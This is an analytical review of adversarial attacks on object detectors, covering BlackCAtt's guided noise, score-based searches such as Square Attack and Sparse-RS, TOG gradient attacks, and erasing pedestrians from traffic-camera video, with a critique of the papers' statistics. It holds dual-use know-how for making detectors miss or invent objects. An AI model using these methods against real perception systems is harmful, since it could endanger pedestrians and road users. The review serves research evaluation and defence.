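Navaratnarajah and colleagues tried this on COCO photographs. They edited the part of each set inside the box and, separately, the part outside it. The four edits were Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, a small shift in position and an offset, which adds a constant to the pixel values. They applied each edit once, without refining it, and counted the images in which it worked. For YOLO, the counts were:

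| Edit | Removals (inside / outside) | Label changes (inside / outside) | Additions (inside / outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1,241 / 337 | 643 / 172 | 689 / 658 |
| Noise | 865 / 358 | 532 / 177 | 740 / 679 |
| Shift | 543 / 303 | 261 / 141 | 744 / 686 |
| Offset | 297 / 254 | 109 / 99 | 683 / 685 |

Every edit outside the box removed some detections, so at least some of the outside pixels affect the detector's output. Inside the box, blur removed four times as many detections as the offset did, probably because blur weakens the differences between neighbouring pixels, which carry an object's edges and texture, while an offset preserves them. However, Navaratnarajah and colleagues did not match the edits by L2 size, and a stronger offset might have removed as many detections as the blur.

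These counts are hard to turn into success rates. Navaratnarajah and colleagues report removal rates of 7.8% inside the box and 3.3% outside. With the counts in the table, those rates imply about 9,400 attempts per edit, but the paper describes only 5,437 YOLO sets. If each edit was tried only on those sets, the rates would be 13.5% and 5.8%.

Successful removals changed an average of 3,001 pixels when the edit was inside the box and 948 when it was outside. Navaratnarajah and colleagues conclude that outside edits need much smaller changes. This comparison favours outside edits, because each edit seems to have covered the whole inside or outside part of a set, and the outside part is usually smaller. The averages therefore reflect the size of the parts on which an edit worked, and a smaller edit might have been enough. Both figures are simple averages over the four edits, but weighted by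 the number of removals, they would be about 3,700 and 960 pixels.

In one of the paper's examples, YOLO detected a cake and drew a box around it that filled most of the picture. Editing a small number of pixels outside the box removed the detection, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues call the blurred version imperceptible. But YOLO's confidence in the cake was 0.273 before the edit. If the detection threshold was 0.25, as the paper's confidence bands suggest, a drop of about 0.023 would have been enough to remove it.

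Blackout is missing from these counts. Navaratnarajah and colleagues show it only in a picture of a cat, without a success rate.

### Two oddities in the counts

YOLO's additions vary little between edits, from 658 to 744, while its removals range from 254 to 1,241. The most plausible explanation is that many of these images contained a second candidate just below the confidence threshold, so almost any change could raise it above the threshold.

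The image selection may have made such cases more common. If Navaratnarajah and colleagues kept only images with exactly one detection here too, an image with a second, borderline candidate was included only if that candidate happened to score below the threshold. A small increase in its score could then add a detection.

In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in traffic video. After they edited parts of a frame, the detector found a few pedestrians it had previously missed, in areas they had not edited. They suggest that small variations in the detector's output pushed these pedestrians' scores over the threshold.

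The published totals don't show whether the same 700 or so images gained a detection under every edit. A harmless change, such as resaving the file with slight compression, would be a useful control. If it also produced several hundred additions, few of the additions in the table could be attributed to the choice of pixels.

Additions vary more on the other two detectors, from 200 to 328 on one and from 253 to 428 on the other. They also outnumber removals by at least 18 to 1 for every edit. This fits the theoretical expectation that objects are easier to add than to remove. YOLO is a partial exception, since blur and noise inside the box cause more removals than additions.

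The paper's results for RT-DETR are also inconsistent. According to the text, successful removals on this detector changed an average of 163 pixels inside the box and 38 outside, the same pattern as for YOLO. Those averages match the table captioned Faster R-CNN. The table captioned RT-DETR shows the opposite pattern, with about 4 pixels inside and 17 outside. Either the captions are swapped or the text uses the wrong table. In both cases, the results for one of the two detectors contradict the claim that edits outside the box succeed with smaller areas. The evidence is weak in any case, because no edit removed more than 18 detections in either table.

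### Edits that destroy the evidence

People can still recognise the cake and the cat after these edits, so the detector is wrong to miss them. If an edit covers or erases the object, reporting nothing may be correct.

Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, used such edits to check whether a detector relied on the right evidence. They trained Faster R-CNN to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay National Park. For the test images, they divided the area around a seal into superpixels, which are small patches of similar pixels. At each step, their program edited the superpixel that lowered the detector's confidence most. It stopped once the confidence fell below 0.5 or after 80 steps. The results were:

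| Edit | Seals no longer detected | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with a constant background colour | 97% | 0.97 |
| Replacement with random pixels | 80% | 0.87 |
| Blur | 21% | 0.27 |

Zhou and colleagues call the second edit "additive noise", but it replaces the original pixels with random values instead of adding to them. Like blackout and unlike plain noise, it removes all of the seal's original texture from the edited superpixels.

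Blur was the least effective edit here but the most effective in the BlackCAtt counts. The type of object may explain part of the difference. From a drone at 60 to 85 metres, a seal is little more than a dark shape on pale ice, and blur leaves that shape largely intact. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that their blurred images kept enough of the seal's form for the detector to recognise it. Many COCO objects have more internal detail that blur can remove.

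In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues tested black fill, which worked on 40 of the 76 test images with Faster R-CNN (53%) and on 44 with YOLO (58%). They reported that it removed 100% of detections, more than any other edit, but that figure includes only the images on which the edit succeeded. Black was much less effective than the background colour, which casts doubt on their conclusion that the detector did not rely primarily on colour. The detector may have mistaken the black patch for a seal, as their error analysis shows it sometimes did with black ice.

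When blacking out a region worked against Faster R-CNN, it changed 0.52% of the image on average. If the blacked-out content had a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, the normalised L2 would be about 9/255, and it would be lower for a dark seal. An L2 limit of 10/255 therefore doesn't rule out edits that hide the decisive part of an animal.

Zhou and colleagues considered a missed seal a good result because it suggested that the detector was responding to the animal and not to the ice around it. But they caution that the edits produce unnatural images, so part of the fall in confidence may come from artefacts rather than the loss of evidence.

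### Replacing a pedestrian with the road behind

Hasan and colleagues removed pedestrians completely from fixed-camera video of a road junction in South Carolina. They replaced them with earlier footage of the same spot and blended the edges into the surroundings. YOLO26 detections fell by 98% at a resolution of 1280 × 720 and by 91% at 1920 × 1080. At the higher resolution, the detector found more pedestrians for whom no earlier footage showed the empty background.

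The reduction for Faster R-CNN was smaller, at about 87%. This detector had also reported many pedestrians where there was only background. The attack replaced that background with an earlier view of it, and the detector made the same mistake again. The lower figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the edit worked on real pedestrians.

With the YOLO detector, the edited frames had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 dB, which corresponds to a normalised L2 of 2.5/255. Inside the replaced regions, the ratio was only about 15.6 dB, or 42/255. The formula r = c√f implies that these regions covered roughly 0.35% of the frame. Deleting the pedestrians caused a smaller L2 change than adding noise of four grey levels to the whole frame, which would leave every pedestrian clearly visible.

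Hasan and colleagues describe the edited frames as visually consistent, but they did not test this with human viewers. They report a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.996, where 1 means identical. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and most of this score comes from the unedited parts of the frame. Three programs for detecting tampered images provide more relevant evidence, distinguishing edited frames from originals with an accuracy of about 50% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that programs trained on this kind of edit might do better.

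A detector that reports no pedestrian in such a frame is describing the image correctly, even though a pedestrian is on the road, so a more accurate detector would not solve this problem. Hasan and colleagues instead propose protecting the video with cryptographic checks and comparing the camera with other sensors.

### Pasted objects and distant detections

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into different places in a picture of a living room and ran a version of Faster R-CNN on the results. The detector often missed the elephant, and in one position it labelled it a chair. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book, or changed another object's label from chair to couch.

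To measure how common this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the original boxes with boxes of the same class in the edited image and calculated an average IoU, with missing or extra boxes lowering the score. They excluded the pasted object's own box. A score of 1 means the other detections did not change. The table gives the share of positions scoring below each limit.

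| Positions included | Below 0.5 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no original box | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Most of the large changes occurred when the pasted object covered part of another one. Even without any overlap, the score fell below 0.5 at 4.5% of positions. The 0.5 limit misses many removals, because the score is still 0.75 if one of four detections disappears and the others stay the same. A limit of 0.95 would catch that case, but it would also count boxes that only moved a little. The table therefore doesn't show exactly how often a distant object vanished.

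Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that feature interference is the main cause. A detector classifies a box using features that can depend on a much larger area of the image, so content outside the box can affect the result. They showed this with a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box did not change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

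NMS may also spread the effect of an edit. If a pasted object hides part of a bicycle and the detector stops reporting the bicycle, an overlapping box that NMS had previously deleted may now survive. That box may then suppress another one further away. Detectors without NMS avoid this chain reaction but not feature interference. Hasan and colleagues' detector newly found pedestrians in untouched parts of a frame, which suggests that an edit can still affect distant detections in recent models.

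A detector may also handle unfamiliar combinations badly, such as an elephant in a living room. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because similar errors appeared when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in the same photograph. The sharp edges around the pasted object could contribute in both cases.

The pasted objects were obvious, and Rosenfeld and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change. They left the cup and the book untouched, and anyone could still recognise both. Missing them was therefore a real error, unlike missing a pedestrian who has been erased from the frame.

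### Why a failed edit proves little

When an edit to a minimal sufficient pixel set removes a detection, either the lost pixels or the new content must have mattered. An edit that leaves the detection in place is harder to interpret, because a sufficient set may not be necessary. The photograph of the bus contained two sufficient sets with no pixels in common, so the model might still recognise the bus from one set if the other were completely blurred.

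Navaratnarajah and colleagues think this could partly explain why their attacks sometimes fail. They edited one set per detection because they knew of no tool that finds several for a detector. Another option would be to edit a minimal set of pixels that is enough on its own to produce the original label and whose removal changes that label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls this a complete explanation. Complete explanations are generally larger than sufficient sets, and ReX can already compute them for classifiers. Navaratnarajah and colleagues expect them to make BlackCAtt more successful but have not yet tested this.

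Successful edits need a control as well. A black square hides part of an object, but it also adds a dark shape and four sharp edges. Placing the same square elsewhere in the picture would show how much of the effect comes from the square itself. The BlackCAtt counts and the seal experiment do not include this comparison. The edits in each study were also not matched in L2 size, so the results can't show whether blur, noise or blackout removes more detections for a given amount of change.

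## Comparisons at equal L2 size: plain noise, boundary noise and guided noise

Testing whether the location of a change matters requires keeping its type and size fixed. In their main experiment, Navaratnarajah and colleagues changed images only by adding noise, and compared five ways of distributing it over an image under the same L2 and LPIPS limits.

The images for each detector were photographs from COCO's test set in which it found exactly one object. The detectors were the smallest version of YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and the large version of RT-DETR. All five methods could use noise scales from 5 to 40. The program looked for a removal, a label change and an addition on every image and kept the best result for each, so one image can count as a success three times.

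### Where each method puts the noise

Plain noise covers every pixel equally, and boundary noise fills a band around the box. The three guided methods use the detection's minimal sufficient pixel set. One adds noise to the part of the set outside the box, one to the part inside, and one to the whole set.

Map blending, which Navaratnarajah and colleagues call "Blended", uses two importance maps from ReX. The usual map ranks pixels by how much they contribute to the detection. For the other map, ReX searches for the pixels that lead to "no detection". The method adds the two maps and uses the sum to choose which pixels in the set receive noise. None of the five methods chooses pixels this way from the usual map alone, so the benefit of adding the second map is unknown.

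The other two guided methods pick the highest points, or peaks, of a single map and let the noise fade with distance from each. The strength at pixel position x is

P(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖x − pᵢ‖² / (2σᵢ²))

Here pᵢ is the position of peak i, αᵢ is its normalised importance on the map, and σᵢ sets its width. The program multiplies random noise by P(x) and adds the result to the image. Around a single peak with α = 1, the noise has full strength at the centre, 61% of it at a distance of σ and 14% at 2σ. The search covers 3 to 15 peaks and several widths.

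The L2 size of such noise is easy to calculate if the peaks don't overlap. Each peak contributes as much as even noise of strength α over a disc of radius σ, because its squared strength adds up to α²πσ². Seven peaks with α = 1 and σ = 10 pixels have the same L2 size as even noise of strength 1 on about 2,200 pixels. At a noise scale of 40, the normalised L2 on a 640 × 640 image would be 2.9/255.

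One version of this method takes its peaks from a ReX map and the other from a D-RISE map. D-RISE needs the detector's scores, so an attacker who sees only labels and boxes could not run the D-RISE version.

### Shrinking a successful change

After a guided method finds a change that works, a refinement step searches for a smaller one. It lowers the noise strength in steps, down to 5% of the starting value, and runs the detector each time. For map blending, it also varies the number of pixels, from the top 1% of the ranking up to all of them, and tries every strength with each number of pixels. It saves a new version only if it improves on the best so far.

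Suppose a detector misses a dog when noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels covers 4% of the image. The normalised L2 is 20 × √0.04 = 4 grey levels, or 4/255 on a 0–1 scale. If the program can halve the noise strength and keep only the most important quarter of those pixels while the detector still misses the dog, the L2 falls to 1/255.

In a photograph of a stop sign, noise around D-RISE peaks with an L2 of only 0.0033 (0.8/255) made YOLO report a fire hydrant instead. Noise around ReX peaks, with an L2 of 0.0038, made it report a bird and a fire hydrant. The D-RISE change was smaller by L2 but larger by LPIPS, at 0.0007 compared with 0.0001 for the ReX change.

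### Success rates on YOLO

The table gives the percentage of images on which each method succeeded. The number before the slash is for LPIPS ≤ 0.05, and the number after it is for L2 ≤ 10/255.

| Method | Removal | Label change | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.29 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.04 |
| Boundary noise | 9.96 / 11.8 | 4.43 / 5.84 | 23.08 / 4.59 |
| Map blending | 28.39 / 32.69 | 17.2 / 22.55 | 49.8 / 25.27 |
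| Peaks from D-RISE | 32.67 / 27.84 | 21.82 / 18.8 | 53.31 / 26.43 |
| Peaks from ReX | 31.18 / 25.06 | 18.61 / 15.1 | 47.53 / 19.76 |

Every guided method did better than boundary noise, for every outcome and under both limits. In their abstract, Navaratnarajah and colleagues report an advantage over the baseline of 2.7 times for removals, 3.86 times for label changes and 5.75 times for additions. These ratios match the L2 results if the baseline is boundary noise and each ratio uses the best guided method for that outcome, which is map blending for removals and label changes and D-RISE peaks for additions. No single method achieves all three ratios. For example, peaks from ReX maps beat boundary noise by factors of 2.1, 2.6 and 4.3 for the same three outcomes.

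Boundary noise also removed far more objects than plain noise. Under the L2 limit, the removal rate was 0.04% for plain noise, 11.8% for boundary noise and between 25% and 33% for the guided methods. A good part of the guided methods' improvement over plain noise can therefore be achieved by knowing only the position of the box, without an importance map.

Well-placed noise can produce these large ratios by moving scores only a few times as far. Suppose that all detections are equally far above the threshold and that the score changes caused by noise are normally distributed. If noise removes 0.04% of detections, a score must fall by 3.35 standard deviations to cross the threshold. In the earlier theoretical example, where 4% of the pixel values held half of the gradient's squared length, good placement made the noise move the score 3.5 times as far. The same fall would then be 0.96 standard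 deviations, and the removal rate would rise to 17%.

D-RISE peaks beat ReX peaks in all six comparisons. Navaratnarajah and colleagues attribute the success of their attacks to "the power of causal pixels", but they also note that a D-RISE map isn't strictly causal. ReX's causal ranking therefore seems unnecessary for a strong attack. Sufficient sets may still matter, because the D-RISE version uses ReX's procedure to extract a sufficient set from its map.

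### The choice of limit changes which outcome is easier

On YOLO, the theoretical expectation that objects are easier to add than to remove holds under the LPIPS limit but not under the L2 limit. Navaratnarajah and colleagues call additions the easiest outcome to trigger, which is true of all five methods under the LPIPS limit, where the guided methods added objects 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as they removed them. Under the L2 limit, all three guided methods and boundary noise removed objects more often than they added them. The rates for boundary noise were 11.8% for removals and 4.59% for additions.

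Most of the reversal comes from the additions, whose rates for the guided methods roughly halve under the L2 limit. This drop is hard to explain. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels exceeds 10/255 only if it covers more than one sixteenth of the image (by the formula r = s√f), which is about 25,600 pixels at 640 × 640. In Navaratnarajah and colleagues' single-edit experiment, successful edits to YOLO's pixel sets changed far fewer pixels, at most about 5,100 on average for any type of edit. Very wide Gaussian peaks could spread the noise further, but that wouldn't explain why the addition rate also halves for map blending, which keeps the noise within the set.

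Many of YOLO's sets may have been much larger than those edits suggest, or the noise scale may not be in grey levels. Navaratnarajah and colleagues do not comment on the drop. Until someone explains it, the L2 figures for additions are less trustworthy than those for removals.

### Success against L2 on three detectors

Navaratnarajah and colleagues also plotted success rates against the L2 limit on the change. On all three detectors, success rises with the limit, as it must, because any change that fits within 4/255 also fits within 10/255. The useful information is in how high each curve is and how early it rises. YOLO's curves climb early because the successful changes on it are concentrated at small L2 and LPIPS values.

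The guided methods outperform both baselines on every detector, with the largest margins on YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The ranking among the guided methods is less consistent. Navaratnarajah and colleagues describe the Gaussian-peak methods as the best at changing labels at every limit, but map blending outperforms both on YOLO at 10/255.

RT-DETR resists the attacks most, but the comparison sets a large RT-DETR against the smallest YOLOv11, so size could account for some of the difference. The result agrees with *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin et al., 2025), which reports that existing attacks work poorly against transformer-based detectors.

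The photographs also differ, because each detector's set contains only images in which it made exactly one detection. In the analysis of pixel sets, this rule left 5,437 images for YOLO, 2,717 for RT-DETR and fewer than 600 for Faster R-CNN. About 84% of RT-DETR's detections had a confidence above 0.91, compared with 24% of YOLO's. Higher confidence makes detections harder to remove, but it doesn't explain why false detections would be harder to add with RT-DETR.

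Faster R-CNN adds boxes most easily. Even without any search, single edits had already added a box in at least 200 of its images, out of fewer than 600. As with YOLO's single edits, the selection of images may partly explain this, especially if Faster R-CNN usually reports many boxes.

For all methods, successful changes tend to have a larger L2 when the detection is more confident. The plot of L2 against confidence probably understates this trend, because it includes only successes and so leaves out the confident detections that no method could affect. L2 also rises with the share of the pixel set that lies inside the box. On YOLO, that share increases with confidence (Spearman correlation 0.30), so it is hard to tell which of the two matters.

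If the main experiment used the same 5,437 images, about 14% of YOLO's detections had a confidence below 0.47 and 31% had one below 0.73. Boundary noise, which removed 11.8% of detections, could then have removed only those below 0.47. Map blending removed 32.69%, so at least some of the detections it removed must have started above 0.73. Their odds had to fall by a factor of at least eight to reach a threshold of 0.25.

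### Unequal amounts of search

All five methods could vary the noise scale. The guided methods also tried three regions per image, and the peak methods tried different numbers and widths of peaks. Navaratnarajah and colleagues put the number of detector runs at about 470 for map blending and at most about 219 for the peaks. Finding the pixel set takes roughly another 2,125, which brings the total for ReX peaks to more than 2,300 runs per image. Map blending also needs a second map. The paper gives no comparable figure for the baselines.

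More attempts can produce more successes even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If plain noise succeeded on 0.04% of attempts and the attempts were independent, 2,344 attempts per image would produce at least one success on 61% of images. Real attempts on the same photograph are far from independent, because an object detected with 0.95 confidence may still be detected after every attempt. The true figure would therefore be lower, but only an experiment that gave each method the same number of attempts could show by how much.

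Guided methods also benefit from refinement. The published algorithm has one refinement branch for map blending and one for Gaussian peaks, but none for the baselines. If a guided method removes a detection with a change of 14/255, refinement may bring it below 10/255, where it counts as a success. A change of the same size from boundary noise would count as a failure unless the search over scales included a weaker version that also worked.

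The plain-noise results suggest that this could be a serious problem. A removal rate of 0.04% on about 5,400 images is two images. Yet 194 of YOLO's detections in the pixel-set analysis had a confidence below 0.29, close to the probable threshold of 0.25. Random noise lowers a score about as often as it raises it, so noise of up to 10 grey levels on every pixel would probably push more than two of these detections below the threshold.

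Plain noise also added objects to only 0.04% of images under the L2 limit. In the single-edit experiment, one edit to part of the pixel set added a detection in 7% to 14% of attempts, depending on which of the published sample sizes is correct. A small shift of the pixels outside the box was enough to add one. The 0.04% figure therefore seems strange, because noise over the entire image changes those pixels too.

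One possible explanation is that the program recorded each plain-noise success at a scale above 10 and never checked whether weaker noise would also have worked. Such a success would exceed the L2 limit and count as a failure. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels to all the images once and counting how often the detections change would be a simple check. If the rate were several per cent, the gap between plain and guided noise would be much smaller than in the table. Boundary noise may have had the same problem.

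### Separating location from search

A fairer test would run the full guided search with the wrong map, such as one from a different photograph. It would keep the number of attempts, the noise strengths and the size of the region the same, so that only the location of the noise changed. If the correct map still removed two or three times as many detections, the location would explain the difference.

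Navaratnarajah and colleagues made a similar comparison using Square Attack, a random search that uses the detector's scores. On RT-DETR with an L2 limit of 4/255, it removed 8.1% of detections when it could change any pixel and 4.7% when confined to the pixel set. On YOLO images with several detections, the rates were almost equal, at 4.4% and 4.2%. This doesn't settle whether location helps purely random noise, because Square Attack uses the scores to choose which changes to keep. In the linear model, an attacker who knows the right direction for every pixel can only do worse by changing fewer of them.

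Yahn and colleagues nevertheless found that location helps in a stronger kind of attack. Their method, AFOG, learns which regions of an image are vulnerable and concentrates the perturbation there while refining it. They tested it on 12 large transformer-based detectors and report an improvement of up to 30.6% over versions without this focus. Even the best case is a much smaller gain than the factors of 2.7 to 5.75 in the BlackCAtt abstract, as one would expect if part of those gains came from extra search. The comparison is rough, because Yahn and colleagues measured something different from BlackCAtt's success rates.

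### What counts as an addition

Navaratnarajah and colleagues count any new box whose confidence exceeds the detection threshold as an addition, wherever it is in the image. A second box labelled "truck" on a car that already has a box would count.

Some new boxes may be correct. The selection rule requires the detector to find exactly one object, but the photograph may contain others that it missed. If noise raises the score of a real but missed chair from 0.24 to 0.26, the noise has added a correct detection. Hasan and colleagues saw this happen with pedestrians in their traffic video. The addition rates are therefore upper limits on how often the noise made a detector report an object that wasn't there. Separating the correct new boxes from the false ones would require comparing them with the objects in each photograph.

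Photographs with a single detection are also easy for the attacks. In the side experiment on images with several detections, additions under an L2 limit of 4/255 succeeded on only 5% to 17% of images, even though the attacks could use scores. Navaratnarajah and colleagues did not run the original five-method comparison on these images.

All the results come from COCO, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test other kinds of images before claiming that the method works generally. The paper is a preprint, which ReX's *Background information* page lists as under review.

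## Noise refined with the detector's scores or gradients

BlackCAtt's guided methods choose where to put noise but set its direction at random. An attacker who can read confidence scores or compute gradients can also choose whether to brighten or darken each part of the image. In the linear model, this choice accounts for most of the gap between random and aligned noise, so a much smaller L2 change should be enough.

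### Searching with scores

Square Attack is a random search. It changes the noise inside one square of the image and runs the detector again. It keeps the change if the score moves in the desired direction and otherwise undoes it. To remove a detection, it tries to lower that detection's score, and to add one, it tries to raise the score of something that the detector doesn't yet report.

Suppose an image consists of 100 squares, and brightening or darkening any one moves the score by one unit, in a direction the attacker doesn't know. If the attacker chooses at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 10 units, up or down. Testing the squares one by one and keeping the better choice each time moves the score by 100 units and takes roughly 100 detector runs.

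Parallel Rectangle Flip applies the same idea to several rectangles at once, switching the noise inside them between brighter and darker. Sparse-RS changes a fixed number of pixels by any amount, so it limits L0 rather than L2. At each step it swaps some of those pixels for others, tries new colours and keeps the result if the score improves.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran each search twice, first with every pixel available and then with only the minimal sufficient pixel set, allowing up to 3,500 iterations per image. They also wrote two versions of BlackCAtt that use scores. The table gives the percentage of single-detection images on which each method succeeded against YOLO, and the average L2 of its successful additions.

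| Method | Limit | Removal | Label change | Addition | L2 of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | L2 ≤ 4/255 | 27.7 | 5.4 | 79.2 | 3.9/255 |
| Square Attack, pixel set only | L2 ≤ 4/255 | 24.0 | 1.3 | 70.4 | 3.4/255 |
| Parallel Rectangle Flip | L2 ≤ 4/255 | 17.7 | 0.2 | 55.6 | 4.0/255 |
| Parallel Rectangle Flip, pixel set only | L2 ≤ 4/255 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 56.4 | 0.7/255 |
| BlackCAtt with scores | L2 ≤ 4/255 | 22.8 | 1.4 | 68.3 | 1.1/255 |
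| Sparse-RS | L0 ≤ 0.5% | 76.9 | 5.6 | 88.2 | 10.3/255 |
| Sparse-RS, pixel set only | L0 ≤ 0.5% | 64.1 | 3.2 | 73.7 | 10.4/255 |
| BlackCAtt peaks with scores | L0 ≤ 0.5% | 58.2 | 4.6 | 65.3 | 7.4/255 |

The detector's scores help most with additions. Without them, the best guided method added objects to 26.4% of images at a limit of 10/255, while Square Attack, which uses them, reached 79.2% at the tighter limit of 4/255. The gain is smaller for removals, because map blending already reached 32.7% at 10/255 without scores. Part of the gain may come from Square Attack's larger number of attempts. Still, with scores, additions are far more common than removals under an L2 limit, as expected given the many background candidates.

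### Fewer pixels, stronger noise

Confining Square Attack to the pixel set lowered its success on removals by 3.7 percentage points, while the share of pixels it changed fell from 98.7% to 7.2%. This is a large reduction in L0, which Navaratnarajah and colleagues present as a large reduction in the size of the attack, but L2 changed much less. For additions, L2 fell only from 3.9/255 to 3.4/255 because the remaining noise became stronger. By the formula r = c√f, the typical change per affected pixel value rose from about 4 grey levels to 15.

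The confined version of Parallel Rectangle Flip, by contrast, kept its noise at around 4 grey levels per affected value, so its L2 dropped to less than a fifth of the unrestricted version's. It still added objects about as often. This is better evidence than the Square Attack result that location matters, at least for additions. Its success rate for removals fell from 17.7% to 11.2%, with an average L2 of about a third of the limit.

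Neither comparison includes a randomly chosen region of the same size. A search over 7% of the pixels has fewer possibilities to explore, so it could be more efficient wherever those pixels are. Under the linear model, however, a random region would hold only about 7% of the gradient's squared length, so even perfectly aligned noise there would have about 26% (√0.07) of the full effect.

Sparse-RS has the highest success rates in the table, but its changes have an L2 size of 0.041, about 2.6 times the limit of 4/255 on the other searches. Changing 0.5% of the values at that size requires a typical change of 148 grey levels, compared with at most 57 under the 4/255 limit. Navaratnarajah and colleagues did not run Sparse-RS under the lower limit or Square Attack at 0.041, so the results don't show which of the two is stronger at equal L2.

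Square Attack averaged 107 detector runs to add a detection and 274 to remove one, and confining it to the pixel set cut the average for additions to 23. These averages seem to leave out failures. Square Attack failed to remove 72% of detections, and if each failure used all 3,500 iterations, the average for removals over all images would be about 2,600. Finding the pixel set takes another 2,125 runs, so the confined search saves time only if an attacker reuses the set for several attacks on the same photograph.

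### RT-DETR and photographs with several objects

On RT-DETR, Square Attack removed only 8.1% of detections but added objects to 93.9% of images, more than on YOLO. When confined to the pixel set, it added objects to 88.1% of images. The three sparse methods removed between 17% and 18% of detections and added objects to at least 90% of images. No method changed the label on more than 3% of images.

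RT-DETR therefore resists removals but not additions. Its removal rates are low because most of its detections in these images had a confidence above 0.91. The additions are harder to explain, since its 300 object queries give it far fewer candidates than a dense detector, yet Square Attack needed an average of just 19 runs to add a box, or 9 when confined to the pixel set. A nine-step search makes little use of the scores. Many of these images may have contained an object that RT-DETR had scored just below the threshold. If so, noise from a different photograph might have worked nearly as well.

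In the side experiment on 200 photographs with several detections, Square Attack's published rates under the L2 limit are 4.4% for removals and 17.3% for additions. The rates for Sparse-RS are 13.0% for removals and 17.6% for additions. The supplement calls these scenes much harder to attack, but the main text calls the results similar to those for single objects.

The published rates look wrong. With 200 images, every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but the table includes 0.1% and 0.3%. All its values are multiples of 0.1%, as they would be if someone had divided by 1,000, and none exceeds 20%, the maximum that 200 images could then produce. Multiplying by five gives 22% removals and 86.5% additions for Square Attack, and 65% and 88% for Sparse-RS. These rates are close to the single-object results and would agree with the main text. However, the program may have attacked about 1,000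 separate detections in the 200 photographs, in which case the drop from the single-object results is real. Until this is resolved, the 4% figure is weak evidence that crowded scenes protect a detector.

### Running the training process backwards

An attacker who has the detector's weights doesn't need to search. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, reversed the way a detector learns. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower a loss. TOG holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image, one step at a time:

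new image = clip(old image − α × sign(gradient of the loss))

The step size is α, and clipping keeps the total change to any pixel value within a limit ε. TOG stands for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". Two terms of YOLOv3's training loss depend on the objectness Cᵢ, the estimated probability that candidate i contains an object:

- L_obj = −Σ log Cᵢ, summed over the candidates responsible for real objects
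- L_noobj = −Σ log(1 − Cᵢ), summed over all other candidates

To remove objects, TOG uses an empty list as the correct answer. No candidate is then responsible for an object, so L_obj and the terms for position and label disappear, and L_noobj covers every candidate. Lowering L_noobj pushes all the objectness scores down. Its gradient with respect to a candidate's log-odds is proportional to Cᵢ, so the gradient for a candidate at 0.9 is 900 times as large as for one at 0.001. The noise therefore acts mainly on the boxes that the attacker has to suppress, and as the highest scores fall, other boxes have more influence on it.

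To add false objects, TOG treats the detector's original output as the correct answer and raises the loss. This increases the objectness of background candidates, again with the strongest push on those that already score highest. It also raises the other loss terms, which lowers the scores of real objects and moves their boxes. TOG's addition noise can therefore also make the detector miss real objects, and a fall in mAP doesn't distinguish these misses from false detections.

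The sign function moves every pixel value by a full step, however small its gradient. This suits an L∞ limit, but under an L2 limit a step along the gradient itself would be more efficient. If the gradient's values follow a bell curve, a sign step has about 80% of the effect of a gradient step of the same L2 length.

Chow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.031, or 8 grey levels, in ten steps. The normalised L2 was therefore at most 8/255. These are their mAP results, in per cent:

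| Detector and dataset | Unaltered | Removal noise | Addition noise | One removal pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet), VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 20.4 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 31.8 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 46.2 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet), COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 12.7 |

The last column comes from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every photograph. Chow and colleagues computed it from 12,800 training images. This took eight hours for the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, but applying the pattern took about a thousandth of a second, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute removal noise for a new image. Computing the pattern required the weights of the detector under attack, although Chow and colleagues describe the universal attack as black-box. The results therefore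 show that the noise works on new images but provide little evidence about whether it works on new detectors.

### The same noise on another YOLOv3

In 2026, Winter and colleagues retested TOG on the VOC 2007 test images, using both TOG's own implementation of YOLOv3 and the one from MMDetection, a widely used software collection. They generated the noise with TOG's implementation. The table shows mAP in per cent.

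| Detector | Unaltered | Removal noise | Addition noise | Untargeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG's YOLOv3 | 78.7 | 17.2 | 37.1 | 1.9 |
| MMDetection's YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 59.5 |

The removal noise cut mAP by 78% of its original value on the detector it was made for, and by 12% on the other implementation. The two networks have the same design but different weights, so their gradients point in different directions, and noise aligned with one gradient is much closer to random noise for the other network. The attacker may therefore need the exact weights as well as the name of the model.

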